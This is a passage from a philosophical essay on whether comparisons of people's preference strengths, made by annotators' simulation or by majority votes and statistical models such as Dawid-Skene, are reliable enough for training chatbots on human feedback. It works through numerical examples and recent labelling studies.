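Most people would compare Ann with Ben by picturing getting each answer as Ann and then as Ben, and noticing which disappointment felt worse. Philosophers of mind call this simulation, which means estimating another person's state of mind by imagining being in that person's position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* mentions that the idea goes back to David Hume and Adam Smith's accounts of sympathy in the eighteenth century.

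If simulation usually gives true comparisons, a reliabilist can accept that comparisons may be justified even when the ratio between Ann's k and Ben's is unknown. Someone who simulates them both could be justified in believing that Ben has more at stake, even without an argument that the method works.

### Goldman's argument

Goldman (1995), in *Simulation and interpersonal utility*, defended simulation as a way to compare different people's utilities. Rossi (2014), in *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered*, identifies two claims in Goldman's article. The first is that ordinary people compare utilities by simulation, and the second is that simulation is a reliable way to do so. Under the reliabilism of Goldman's 1979 paper, beliefs formed by a reliable process are justified, so comparisons made by simulation would be justified if the second claim is true.

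1. Ordinary people compare each other's utilities by simulation.
2. Simulation is a reliable process for making such comparisons.
3. A belief that comes from a reliable process is justified, unless something defeats it.
4. Ordinary comparisons of utility are therefore justified, unless something defeats them.

Suppose Ana has to judge the blunt and gentle replies to the user with the frightening diagnosis. She works out from his message what he believes and wants, then imagines having those beliefs and desires as she reads the blunt reply. If it upsets her, she concludes that it would upset him too. To compare him with a user who would welcome bluntness, she does the same for the second user and judges which imagined reaction was stronger. Both reactions were in her own mind, so she can compare them as she would compare two disappointments of her own. Even Jevons thought that people weigh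 their own feelings against each other all the time.

Goldman distinguishes this deliberate exercise from what he calls "low-level" simulation. According to an edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the low-level kind is usually automatic, and happens when seeing someone do something activates the mechanisms in the observer's brain that would produce similar behaviour. Ana can't see the user, so she has to rely on the deliberate kind. The entry says people doing this typically stop once they have worked out which options would attract the other person and which would not. This is enough to predict a choice, but to compare gains Ana also needs to know how strong the attraction is.

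Philosophers disagree about the first premise. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, describes the main rival view, theory-theory, which holds that people work out what others think and want by applying general principles about behaviour, without empathy. Many accounts combine theory and empathy, and Goldman's later version gives theory a supporting role. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1982), thought "simple reflection" was enough to show that people compare by imaginative empathy. Vlaovic (2006), in *Utility Comparisons Naturalized*, replies that his own reflection shows no such thing. He makes quick comparisons all the time without knowing how, and can't remember ever imagining himself in someone else's position to make one.

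Introspection is weak evidence for or against the first premise, since much of the process may be unconscious. But a developer doesn't need to settle whether the premise is true of people in general. The developer can instruct annotators to imagine being the user, and if they comply, the premise is true of them, so the developer only needs to worry about the second premise.

### What has to go right

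Simulation starts from beliefs about the other person, so it can be at most what Goldman called conditionally reliable, meaning that its outputs are mostly true when its inputs are true. Ana must be right about what the user believes and wants, and she must keep her own tastes out of the simulation. Her mind must also react to the pretended beliefs and desires as his reacts to the real ones.

Harsanyi gives the example of a person who intensely dislikes seafood and fails to set that taste aside, judging how much a devoted fish eater enjoys fish by their own disgust. He says sensible people seldom make so obvious a mistake, but they may make subtler ones of the same type. Psychologists use the term "false consensus effect" for people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their choices and opinions.

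When Ana projects her own feelings onto other people, her comparison can go wrong if she exaggerates some of their feelings and understates others, but not if she exaggerates or understates them all by the same proportion. Suppose the blunt reply saves one user time, a gain of 1, and upsets another, a loss of 3. Ana hates wasting time and shrugs off rudeness, so she imagines the gain as twice its real size and the loss as half. She compares a gain of 2 with a loss of 1.5 and wrongly concludes that the blunt reply is better for the two users together. If she had imagined both at half their real size, she would have compared 0.5 with 1.5 and correctly concluded that the blunt reply is worse.

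A difference between the users themselves is much harder to detect. Suppose two users have the same beliefs, tastes and background, but one feels everything ten times as strongly as the other. Ana uses her own mind to imagine being each of them, so she has the same reaction both times and judges that they have equal amounts at stake. She could allow for the difference if somebody told her about it, but that information is already an interpersonal comparison, and whoever supplied it needed some other way of making it.

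Simulation therefore treats people as equally sensitive unless the inputs include a difference in sensitivity. This does no harm if people who match in every other respect feel alike. Otherwise, Ana can get many comparisons wrong however careful she is.

How many comparisons Ana gets wrong depends on how much people differ in how strongly they feel and on how close the comparison is. Suppose half of all people feel things at strength 1 and half at strength 3, and nobody can tell which is which. Ana's simulation puts one user's loss at twice another user's gain. She is right unless the loser feels at strength 1 and the gainer at strength 3, which happens in a quarter of randomly chosen pairs. If she puts the loss at four times the gain, she is always right, because four times 1 is still more than 3. This may be why the parents in the soup example feel so sure. The gap between Adam's preference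 and Eve's is wide enough that the parents would be right even if children differed a fair amount in how strongly they feel.

With thousands of users, differences in sensitivity would tend to average out if they were unrelated to which reply people prefer. For the blunt and gentle replies, they seem likely to be related, since people who feel things strongly may well prefer the gentle one.

Rossi focuses on Goldman's claim that simulation is reliable. He first revises the account of how people compare to fit the version of simulation theory in Goldman's 2006 book *Simulating Minds*, then develops and assesses the arguments that the process is reliable. He concludes that under certain conditions "there may be room for a scientifically acceptable solution". This is much more cautious than the unqualified second premise that simulation is reliable.

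On Goldman's 1979 theory, an ordinary person's comparison can be justified even if nobody can show that the process behind it works. But scientists usually expect each other to show that their methods work. A developer who publishes the claim that a chatbot is better for people overall is more like a scientist, because other people are supposed to be able to rely on that claim.

### Predicting choices and matching strengths

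A researcher can check Ana's simulations by having her predict users' choices, but she only has to get the direction of each preference right to predict a choice. Correct predictions are therefore no evidence that she has got the sizes of the preferences right. Suppose eight of ten users prefer the blunt reply, two prefer the gentle one, and Ana predicts all ten choices correctly. Each of the eight gains 1 from the blunt reply. If the other two lose 2 each, the blunt reply is better by 4 in total. If they lose 10 each, it is worse by 12. Ana scores ten out of ten in both cases.

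If Ana can also predict how often each user would pick the same reply when a close choice is repeated, she learns something about the strength of that user's preference. But she still cannot separate strength from consistency, just as the developer could not with Ann's and Ben's repeated choices.

Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence between mind and brain*, describes a case where even complete knowledge of people's choices misleads. John and another person each have the thing they would choose over anything else, but John is depressed and the other person is quite happy. Anyone who compares them only by their choices must conclude that they are equally well off and that John's depression is irrelevant. Sevilla rejects this conclusion, arguing that how well a life goes depends on the person's evaluative attitudes, the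 states of mind that attach positive or negative value to things, and that these are only contingently related to what the person chooses.

This helps Goldman's case in one way, because simulation is at least an attempt to capture the state of mind. A good simulation of John would reveal his depression, but nobody can check its accuracy as they can check a prediction of his next purchase.

An annotator may also be unable to simulate some people at all. Adler (2014) argues in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* that an observer cannot fully identify with someone whose welfare depends on attributes the observer couldn't acquire without becoming a different person. Gandjour repeats Adler's example of an observer born in 1980 who has to rank a life in the first century BC against one in the sixteenth century. Annotators face more ordinary cases, such as a hearing annotator who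 might imagine losing her hearing, when the user she is trying to simulate was born deaf and never experienced that loss.

Adler proposes replacing empathy with sympathy. The observer asks what she would want for the other person out of unreserved concern for them, without having to imagine being them. Gandjour objects that an observer who lacks or chooses to ignore background information may be biased. For example, a physical limitation might seem less serious in someone who lived long ago than in someone alive today, when medicine can do more. An annotator who has seen only one message from a user has very little background information, whether she uses empathy or sympathy.

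### Harsanyi's similarity postulate

Harsanyi thought that people compare by asking themselves what they would prefer, and how much satisfaction they would get, if they had the other person's position, tastes, education and psychological make-up. This simulation depends on his explicit "similarity postulate", that it is reasonable to assume two people's basic psychological reactions will be much the same once proper allowance has been made for such differences. He thought that someone with enough information who made a real effort could probably reach reasonably good estimates, but someone with little information might be quite wrong.

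Harsanyi grants that nobody can test the postulate directly, because nobody has direct access to another person's feelings. He treats it as an assumption that people bring to the evidence and gives two reasons for accepting it.

His first reason is that every choice between hypotheses depends on assumptions of this sort. Infinitely many hypotheses fit any set of facts, and scientists choose among them by criteria such as simplicity, which do not come from the facts. If two people behave in exactly the same way, or we have properly allowed for the differences in their behaviour, it would be arbitrary to assume a further hidden difference between their feelings.

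His other reason is that we already rely on similarity to conclude that other people are conscious. A world in which everyone else was a mindless robot would look exactly like this one, but he says we reject that possibility because people are so similar that it would be absurd to suppose that only one is conscious. He finds it illogical to accept this and then refuse to assume that a good dinner gives other people about as much satisfaction as it gives us, after allowing for differences in taste, health and bodily needs.

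Harsanyi's second reason seems to prove less than he wants. The idea that everyone else is a robot supposes an extraordinary difference between one person and all the others. Someone can find that absurd and still think it quite likely that some people feel things twice as strongly as others, which would mean that sensitivity varies, as height and eyesight do. Sevilla objects more generally that the approach begs the question, because it assumes perfectly sympathetic preferences when the problem was how anyone could know another person's mind.

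Harsanyi also replies to those who doubt that people are good at such comparisons. Someone who must decide which family member most needs food may misjudge it badly, but can't let them all go hungry because of philosophical scruples. This is a fair point about what to do, but Feldman and Conee would say that it gives the person a practical reason to choose somebody without making it any more likely that the one chosen needs the food most.

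### Rossi's case against the arguments for similarity

In his doctoral thesis, *Interpersonal comparisons of utility*, Rossi (2009) asks whether anyone can have scientifically justified beliefs about how the strengths of different people's preferences compare. He thinks they can if we can justify the assumption that people are similar. He argues that neither an inference to the best explanation (that similarity explains the evidence better than its rivals do) nor a nativist argument (which appeals to what people are born with) justifies it. He finds a limited justification only in a "modest" transcendental argument that depends on a coherentist view of justification.

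His 2006 paper shows how an inference to the best explanation might fail. Suppose that two people behave identically. On one theory, their preferences are equally strong, and on another, the strengths differ. Rossi adds a third theory, which describes each person's preferences but leaves open how they compare.

He argues that the theory of equal strength doesn't explain more than the others. The strength of Adam's dislike of tomatoes helps to cause his behaviour, and so does the mildness of Eve's feelings about chowder, but neither child's behaviour depends on how the two compare. An observer can use further evidence to refine an account of how much Adam prefers clams to tomatoes, and do the same for Eve's preferences, without ever relating the two.

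The theory that posits a sameness between people is more parsimonious than the theory that posits a hidden difference, as Harsanyi said. But it is not clearly more parsimonious than the neutral theory, which posits neither and so, strictly, posits the least. Rossi admits that people may have conflicting intuitions about this, and claims only that parsimony gives no conclusive reason to believe that comparisons have a factual basis.

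Assuming that people feel equally strongly makes it simpler to take decisions that affect several of them. But Rossi thinks people value these decisions for being fair. If so, the assumption is really based on fairness, which is a reason to treat people as if they felt equally strongly, not evidence that they do.

These arguments are less damaging than they first appear. A comparison can be true or false even if it causes nothing. When two boulders each dent the ground, neither dent depends on how their weights compare, yet one boulder may be heavier. The appeal to neutrality also applies to much more than these comparisons, since suspending judgement is always more parsimonious than believing something, and few people would conclude that they should suspend judgement about everything they don't need for an explanation. And a defender of Harsanyi could say that a single law linking strength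 of preference to behaviour in all human beings is simpler than a separate law for each person. Rossi can answer that simplicity may be convenient without being a sign of truth, a worry he raises and then sets aside. An evidentialist who thinks that simplicity is a sign of truth can reasonably find some support here for the claim that people are similar, though not much for the claim that they are exactly alike.

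The nativist argument is easier to object to, because inherited traits still vary from person to person. People inherit most of their emotional makeup from common ancestors, so it is plausible that nearly everyone would find a serious diagnosis frightening. But some may find it more frightening than others, just as people inherit legs from common ancestors and still differ in leg length.

Goldman's argument can withstand these objections because reliabilism does not require anyone to establish that people are similar. If people are in fact sufficiently alike, simulation is reliable and the comparisons people make with it are justified, even if every argument for similarity fails. Otherwise the comparisons are unjustified, however natural they feel. Someone who accepts Goldman's theory knows what their justification depends on but not yet whether they have it, and trying to find out by simulating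 more people would be circular.

Some philosophers look to the brain instead. Vlaovic proposes that a fact about what neuroscientists call learning makes a comparison true, and Sevilla proposes that each type of evaluative attitude corresponds to a type of brain state. If either is right, scientists could one day compare Ann with Ben without imagining anything, and they could certainly discover differences between the two brains that Ana would miss. But they would still have to assume that the same brain state goes with the same strength of feeling in both people, which is another, more detailed similarity postulate.

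### Gandjour's objection about scales

Gandjour argues that several well-known models do not provide comparisons of strength, even if we grant their assumptions. He discusses Harsanyi, Adler and a 2011 article in which Rossi defends a "principle of similarity". According to this principle, when we interpret other people's behaviour, we believe they would form the same preferences as we would in the same circumstances.

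Most comparisons that matter involve people in different circumstances. For these, Gandjour says, Rossi's principle yields only a ratio scale, which fixes a zero for each person and shows how strongly they prefer one thing relative to another. Suppose the zero is getting no answer from the chatbot, Ann's utilities are 6 for x and 3 for y, and Ben's are 2 for x and 4 for y. Ann values x twice as much as y, and Ben values y twice as much as x. Multiplying both of Ben's numbers by ten leaves his ratio unchanged but raises his gain from getting y instead of x from 2 to 20, while Ann's gain from getting x instead of y is still 3. A utilitarian therefore can't tell from the ratios whose gain is larger.

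Harsanyi knew that people's utilities alone were not enough to compare them. Vlaovic explains that Harsanyi wanted whoever makes the comparison to use their best judgement to choose a conversion ratio for each person, then multiply that person's utilities by it to put everyone on a common unit. Gandjour correctly replies that nobody can deduce these ratios from the utilities. The judgement therefore needs another source, which for Harsanyi is imaginative empathy.

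Gandjour concludes that a utilitarian needs an absolute scale, one with natural units. That requirement seems too strong. To add up gains and losses, we need a unit that is the same for everyone, but it can be any size, just as we can add distances in miles or metres. His objection to models that lack a common unit still holds.

This objection is weaker against Goldman's 1995 argument. Gandjour describes Goldman's theory of simulation, but not his use of it to compare people's utilities. When Ana simulates both users and compares her reactions, she uses her own unit for both. She may be wrong to assume that the users' feelings come in that unit too, but that is the old worry about similarity, not a new one about scales. The objection applies fully to an annotator who stops, as people typically do, once she knows which reply each user would find attractive.

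### Annotators who judge for others, and models that predict answers

A developer who wants to use simulation could change the instructions from "pick the answer you prefer" to "pick the answer that is better for the people who will read it". On the judgement reading, Ana's label is then her opinion about which answer is better for those readers, and it may be true. If people are similar enough and Ana knows enough about the readers, her opinion can be justified under Goldman's theory.

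An annotator seldom knows enough about the users whose positions she has to imagine. She sees a request, perhaps a single sentence, and has to imagine everyone who might send it. Where the message leaves a gap, she will probably fill it with someone like herself. The developer knows this, and knows that Harsanyi thought good estimates require the kind of information she lacks. A developer who ignores this resembles Jones, who went on trusting his memories after his parents told him not to, and a reliabilist would withdraw approval for the same reason. The developer could improve matters by giving annotators facts about the users, or by asking users how they reacted and showing annotators where they had gone wrong. This would correct some errors about tastes and beliefs, but not an error about overall sensitivity, because the users' reports do not share a unit.

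Developers can also have a language model predict what people would say or choose. Such a model may be very accurate, but Goldman's argument doesn't support its comparisons. Ana has some reason to expect a user's mind to work like hers, since they are both human. A language model is a different kind of thing from the people whose answers it predicts, and it can predict those answers from patterns in text whether or not anything in it resembles their feelings. This looks more like theory-theory than simulation, though without any explicit theory. To call the model's comparisons reliable, a developer needs evidence from its predictions and has to check exactly what it was predicting.

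A model can predict a group's preferences well but its individual members' preferences badly. Suppose 70 per cent of users prefer the blunt reply and 30 per cent the gentle one, and a model assigns preferences to individuals at random in those proportions. It gets the split exactly right, but its prediction for any one user is correct with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent, which is worse than the 70 per cent it would score by predicting "blunt" every time. A developer needs accurate individual predictions to find out whether the people hurt by bluntness are also those with the most at stake.

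Even a model that predicted every individual's choices perfectly would not reveal the ratio between Ann's k and Ben's. Developers could instead train it to predict the ratings of strength people give. But it would then learn how Ann and Ben use the rating scale, including any habit Ben has of calling everything a 9.

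## Whether agreement among many annotators makes a label reliable

Developers collect labels from hundreds of annotators, so a mistake by one of them may do little harm. If the annotators make different mistakes, the majority can be right far more often than any one of them.

Agreement among annotators is easy to measure, but it is only consistency, either between annotators or in one annotator's judgements over time. Many labelling papers call it reliability. Reliability in Goldman's sense is a tendency to give true results, so a bathroom scale that always shows two kilos too many is consistent but not reliable. Consistency among many annotators might still be a sign of reliability, and for some questions there is a proof that it can be.

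### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet showed how a majority can be more reliable than its members. His result, now known as the jury theorem, concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers. In its simplest form it has these assumptions:

- One of the answers is correct, whatever the voters think.
- The voters are independent, so that one voter's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely.
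- Every voter has the same probability p of choosing the correct answer, and p is above one half.

If the number of voters n is odd, the majority is right with probability

P(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k voters are right. As n grows, this probability approaches 1.

If annotators judging which cleaning advice contains a dangerous error are each right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote of five is right about 68 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 98 per cent. On Goldman's account, a developer who believes what those 101 annotators conclude could be justified, even though no single annotator is very reliable. But the result depends heavily on how accurate each annotator is. If each is right 51 per cent of the time, a majority vote of 101 is right only about 58 per cent of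 the time. If each is right 40 per cent of the time, the vote is right about 2 per cent of the time, and adding annotators makes it less accurate.

The assumption of independence matters just as much. Suppose each annotator is right 70 per cent of the time on four questions out of five. On the fifth, the wrong answer is worded more confidently, and each annotator is right only 20 per cent of the time. Each annotator is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, but a majority of 101 is almost always right on the ordinary questions and almost always wrong on the others. The majority is therefore right about 80 per cent of the time, rather than the 98 per cent expected if their errors were independent, and adding more annotators would not help.

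We can also work out how much evidence a vote provides. If both answers are equally likely to be correct before the vote and p is 60 per cent, each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote against it divides them by 1.5. A vote of three to two therefore leaves a 60 per cent chance that the majority is right, while five to nil leaves 88 per cent, a difference that is lost if the developer records only the winning answer.

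### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

To use the theorem, a developer needs some idea of how often annotators are right. In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's accuracy from the labels alone by treating the correct label as a hidden quantity.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo label the same 20 pairs of answers, choosing the safer answer in each. They all agree on 12 pairs. Cleo disagrees with the other two on five pairs, Ben on two and Ana on one. For simplicity, assume that either answer is equally likely to be the safer one and that each annotator's accuracy is the same on every pair.

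1. Take the majority's verdicts as provisional labels. Ana agrees with 19 of the 20, Ben with 18 and Cleo with 15, so their provisional accuracies are 95, 90 and 75 per cent.
2. Use these accuracies to work out how likely each label is to be correct. On the pair where Ana stands alone, either she is right and the others are wrong (0.95 × 0.10 × 0.25, or about 0.024) or she is wrong and they are right (0.05 × 0.90 × 0.75, or about 0.034). She therefore has a 41 per cent chance of being right, although she was in the minority.
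3. Recalculate everyone's accuracy, giving partial credit for labels that are only probably correct. Ben falls to 89 per cent and Cleo to 72, partly because they may have been wrong to disagree with Ana.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing. They settle at about 98 per cent for Ana, 86 for Ben and 71 for Cleo. Ana now has a 79 per cent chance of being right on the pair where she stood alone, so the method overturns the majority's verdict.

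The rates at which annotators agree are enough to determine their accuracies. Two independent annotators with accuracies p and q agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and twice that probability, minus 1, equals (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Ana and Ben agree on 17 pairs, Ana and Cleo on 14, and Ben and Cleo on 13, which gives three equations for the three unknown accuracies.

The equations have another solution, in which Ana is right 2 per cent of the time, Ben 14 per cent and Cleo 29 per cent. It fits the labels equally well, because people who are nearly always wrong about a question with two answers also nearly always agree. The method reaches the solution with high accuracies only because it starts from the majority's verdicts, which amounts to assuming that annotators are mostly right. Condorcet had to assume this too, and no amount of agreement can establish it. A developer could check this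 assumption by testing the annotators on some pairs with known answers.

### A chatbot trained on estimated accuracies

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply this method to chatbot training in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Their annotators can also call a pair a tie, so the method estimates nine probabilities for each annotator, one for every combination of correct label and chosen label. An annotator's reliability score is the average of the three probabilities of choosing correctly. Someone who labelled at random would score one third, and the average score in one of their datasets was 0.646.

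They then drop every pair whose most probable label is a tie. Among the remaining pairs, they give more weight in training to those on which annotators with high scores agree. If all five annotators of a pair have equal scores, a unanimous vote gets a weight of about 0.88 and a three-to-two vote about 0.51. Ordinary training would weight both equally.

Huang and colleagues tried this on two public datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators. HelpSteer2 has 11,824 comparisons but does not identify its annotators, so the researchers treated labels in the same list position as if they came from one person. Each HelpSteer2 reliability score may therefore reflect several people's habits.

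On each dataset, they trained two small open models by three methods, with and without the new technique, and measured how often a judge preferred the models' answers to those of older GPT-4 models. With the technique, 32 of the 36 scores rose, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount, and four fell slightly. With DPO, a widely used training method that needs no separate reward model, Llama-3-8B's win rate on the benchmark of harder requests rose from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent. The largest gains came with another method, SimPO, which had performed very badly on HelpSteer2. There the technique raised one of Llama's win rates from 12.3 to 25.6 per cent, still below the 31.6 per cent the model scored before this training.

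The judge in both benchmarks is another language model. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that the technique removes something from the data that makes chatbots worse by that model's standards, but much weaker evidence that the new labels are more accurate about people.

The technique also removes every pair it labels as a tie from the training data. Ties make up 29 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 32 per cent in HelpSteer2, compared with about 12 per cent in both when the developer simply pools the votes. Huang and colleagues regard the removed pairs as ambiguous and noisy, and many probably are, but annotators may disagree on some of them because they want different things.

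The method assumes a "latent true preference" for each pair, which Huang and colleagues describe as the real difference in quality between the answers. They say it serves as a statistical estimator and isn't intended to force a single objectively correct answer. This qualification is sensible, but it changes what the scores mean. If a pair has no correct answer, a low score means that an annotator's labels fit poorly with everyone else's, not that the annotator is often wrong.

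### Sixty small gains and forty large losses

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Micha (2025) finds that the usual Bradley–Terry fit also assumes a shared truth. But if labels are read as preferences, a label that goes against the majority need not be an error.

Suppose 60 people prefer answer x by 1 unit each, and 40 prefer answer y by 3 units each, in a unit that is the same for everyone. The majority prefers x, but choosing x over y gains the majority 60 units and loses the minority 120, so y is better in total by 60 units.

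Suppose a developer draws 101 annotators at random from a large population divided in the same proportions. Each has a 60 per cent chance of preferring x, so by the same calculation as before, the majority picks x about 98 per cent of the time. This procedure is highly reliable for finding out what most people prefer, but it misidentifies the answer with the larger total equally often, and adding annotators makes that error more likely. The labels would look the same if the 40 per cent who prefer y did so by only 1 unit each, in which case x would give the larger total.

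A procedure is therefore reliable only for a particular claim. A developer who infers "x is better overall" from "most people prefer x" is also assuming something about how much people gain and lose. The jury theorem doesn't support that assumption, however many people vote.

Dawid and Skene's method can reduce the minority's influence further. Suppose the hundred people label many pairs, agreeing on half and dividing 60 to 40 on the rest, with the same people on each side every time. The simple two-label version of the method gives each of the 60 an accuracy of 100 per cent and each of the 40 an accuracy of 50 per cent. Random guessing would also be 50 per cent accurate, so the method gives the minority's votes no weight. If the groups divided on every pair, it would give the 40 an accuracy of zero and treat each of their votes for y as evidence for x.

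A developer who looked more closely could see that something was wrong, because the 40 keep agreeing with one another, and people tossing coins would not. Their dissent is therefore systematic, but the pattern doesn't show whether the groups want different things or one of them shares a mistake.

Methods that look for careless annotators face a similar ambiguity. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, want to train on the choices of ordinary chatbot users, some of whom click without reading. They show each user answers from two different models, A and B, and give the probability that the user picks A's answer as

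1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick A, and η measures attention, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. In an example from Cai and Li, a user picks A 60 per cent of the time. This could mean that μ is 0.6 and η is 1, or that μ is 1 and η is 0.2. We cannot tell from the choices which is true, just as we could not use Ben's choices to separate how much he cared from how consistent he was.

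Cai and Li get round this with outside information. In their main analysis, they assume that μ is known and the same for every user, and they suggest estimating it from a few tens of pairs labelled by engineers or language experts. The assumption is reasonable if A is the better model for everyone. But suppose μ is 0.7 and a careful user picks A only half the time because she likes B's shorter answers. She gets an attention level of zero, and the developer discards her labels. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when the assumption fails, which would help if the developer could tell which users belong together.

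### How much dissent is error

Annotators can disagree even when none of them has misread anything. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One annotator cares most about accuracy, another about referring the user to an expert and a third about reducing the user's anxiety. Each may prefer a different answer, although they all think all three aims are desirable. But when Buyl and colleagues examined two real safety datasets, they also found that annotators often used their discretion arbitrarily. A developer would therefore be wrong to assume that dissent is always noise or always a considered point of view.

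The PRISM dataset shows how much preferences vary in practice. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and collected 8,011 of their conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers encouraged them to talk about their values or something controversial. They saw up to four answers to each opening message and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see.

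The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, one model dropped four places among participants from the US, another dropped seven in Asia and a third rose seven in Africa. Random samples of 100 people also gave quite different rankings, so chance may explain part of these shifts. People in different places also ask about different things, but Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed within small groups of participants who had written essentially the same message, such as seven religious and seven irreligious people who asked whether God exists. In the US sample, the most popular model was the favourite only 45 per cent of the time when it appeared among the answers.

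This is strong evidence that disagreement about chatbots is often more than random error around one shared ranking, but it does not show how much anybody gains or loses. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings carry "less interpersonal comparability than ordinal preferences", yet they use a model's average rating as one of their two measures of welfare. In one experiment, they let random groups of Americans choose a model for everybody. Models chosen by groups of 100 white participants tended to have a higher average rating across the whole population than models chosen by representative groups of 100, but a lower one among non-white people.

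Whether such a change is an improvement overall depends on how much a point on the slider represents for each person. If 70 people go up by 2 points each and 30 go down by 4 each, the total rises by 20 points. But if the 30 use the slider more cautiously, so that each of their points represents 1.5 times as much, the total falls by 40. Kirk and colleagues' data are consistent with either possibility.

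Some labels may mark a reply as the loser when it is hardly worse than the winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 20 Malaysian participants 107 prompts based on local online discussions. Three participants judged the three replies to each prompt, marking each reply as acceptable or not rather than picking a winner. For 85 of the prompts (79 per cent), two or more replies were each acceptable to at least two of the three participants. A developer who keeps only the most accepted reply would discard the other acceptable ones.

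Chua and colleagues take this as a sign of several culturally grounded points of view, each with majority support. The 79 per cent alone is poor evidence for that. Participants accepted replies in 625 of 963 judgements, or about 65 per cent. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, each reply would have had about a 72 per cent chance of winning a majority, and about 80 per cent of prompts would have had two or more such replies.

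The participants' written reasons are more informative. For a prompt about using the Malay language in a private company, all three accepted a pragmatic reply, and two also accepted another because it explained the tension between national identity and business practice. People who would have chosen different replies may still be content with either, in which case it matters little whose favourite is selected.

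The participants' answers don't show that "acceptable" is the shared zero in List's classification, the point that means the same for everybody. Two people could each get a reply they just barely accept and still not be equally well off. Some participants accepted 1.33 of the three replies on average and others as many as 2.69, though they saw different prompts, which may explain part of the gap.

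### How annotators use rating scales

It is hard to tell from chatbot ratings whether people use the scale differently or just like different things. A study of art experts, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, May 2026), comes closer to separating the two. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts assigned to the 50 paintings in each of three categories. Each expert scored their 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, then compared the same paintings in pairs after a two-day break.

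The experts agreed more when making comparisons than when giving scores. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. The experts were also fairly consistent with themselves, giving the same verdict on 78 to 93 per cent of the pairs that came up twice.

Their use of the numbers varied much more. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10 to 81 per cent. The three groups judged different paintings, but each set included good, medium and poor ones. Every expert had also studied reference paintings that illustrated each score, and could look at them again at any time. If trained specialists with shared examples differ this much, crowdworkers with a slider and no examples could easily differ at least as much.

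When scores are averaged, an expert who uses the whole scale has more influence than one who uses only part of it. If one expert gives x a 4 and y a 3, while another gives x a 1 and y a 5, y has the higher average, 4 to 2.5. That is fair if the second expert really sees a much larger difference between them, but not if that expert just tends to give extreme scores. Asking experts only which option is better removes this problem, but it also discards any real difference in how strongly they prefer one.

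Statisticians can correct for personal scoring habits when everybody is rating the same thing. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, on a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness. Raters answered ten questions about each comment, most of them with five possible responses. The model gives the log-odds of choosing one response over the next milder one as

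θ − δ − α − τ

where θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how difficult the question is, α is how high a bar the rater sets and τ belongs to the response. It can separate the rater's bar from the comment's hatefulness because it assumes that θ is the same for every rater. It also assumes that a given increase in θ shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount, which is like setting everyone's k to 1.

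Both assumptions make sense when people judge a comment, but not when Ana and Ben each rate how much they like an answer, because they may differ in taste and in consistency.

Zhao and colleagues use a different correction. They treat paintings that the experts scored almost alike as fixed points, and fit the comparison results to them. Two statistical procedures then produced the same result for 98.5 per cent of pairs. Because both procedures use the same comparisons and fixed points, their agreement is not independent confirmation. Zhao and colleagues say that the fixed points define a scale the experts agree on, not a universal one. To apply this correction to gains and losses, a developer would need to find outcomes that matter equally to everyone, which would require comparing how much outcomes matter to different people.

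Using language models as raters would reduce the variation. *StereoTales* (2026) compared how 23 models and a group of human annotators rated the harmfulness of stereotypes. The typical spread of scores for a single item was 0.61 among the models and 1.00 among the people, and individual models tended to avoid the top score. The models could be more consistent because they learned from similar text and share the same blind spots, in which case they would not satisfy Condorcet's assumption of independence. Some of the variation among the people may also reflect real differences in who finds a stereotype hurtful.

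Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate comments from the hate speech collection and found that models can agree on ratings that do not form a sensible scale. On the question about violence, the models agreed well, scoring 0.758 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. But the fitted values of τ were out of order, so the threshold for a stronger response was sometimes lower than the threshold for a weaker one. Sachdeva and Boudol conclude that agreement alone cannot establish that a rating scale works.

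A model's scores also depend on the scale the developer gives it. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that changing one feature of the scale moved models' scores by about 0.10, even after normalisation to a common range, and put about 20 per cent of texts in a different category. If a developer asked a model to rate how much each user would lose from a blunt reply, using a scale from −2 to 2 instead of 1 to 5 might change who appears to lose most.

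## Whether a procedure can be reliable where there may be no fact to get right

Suppose a developer changes a rating scale and a different user then appears to lose most. Perhaps neither result is wrong, because there is no fact about which of the two users loses more. In that case, a better scale, more careful annotators or better statistical methods would not make the comparison more accurate.

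A sceptic can turn this thought into an argument against relying on reliability:

1. A procedure's reliability is the share of true results among its true and false results.
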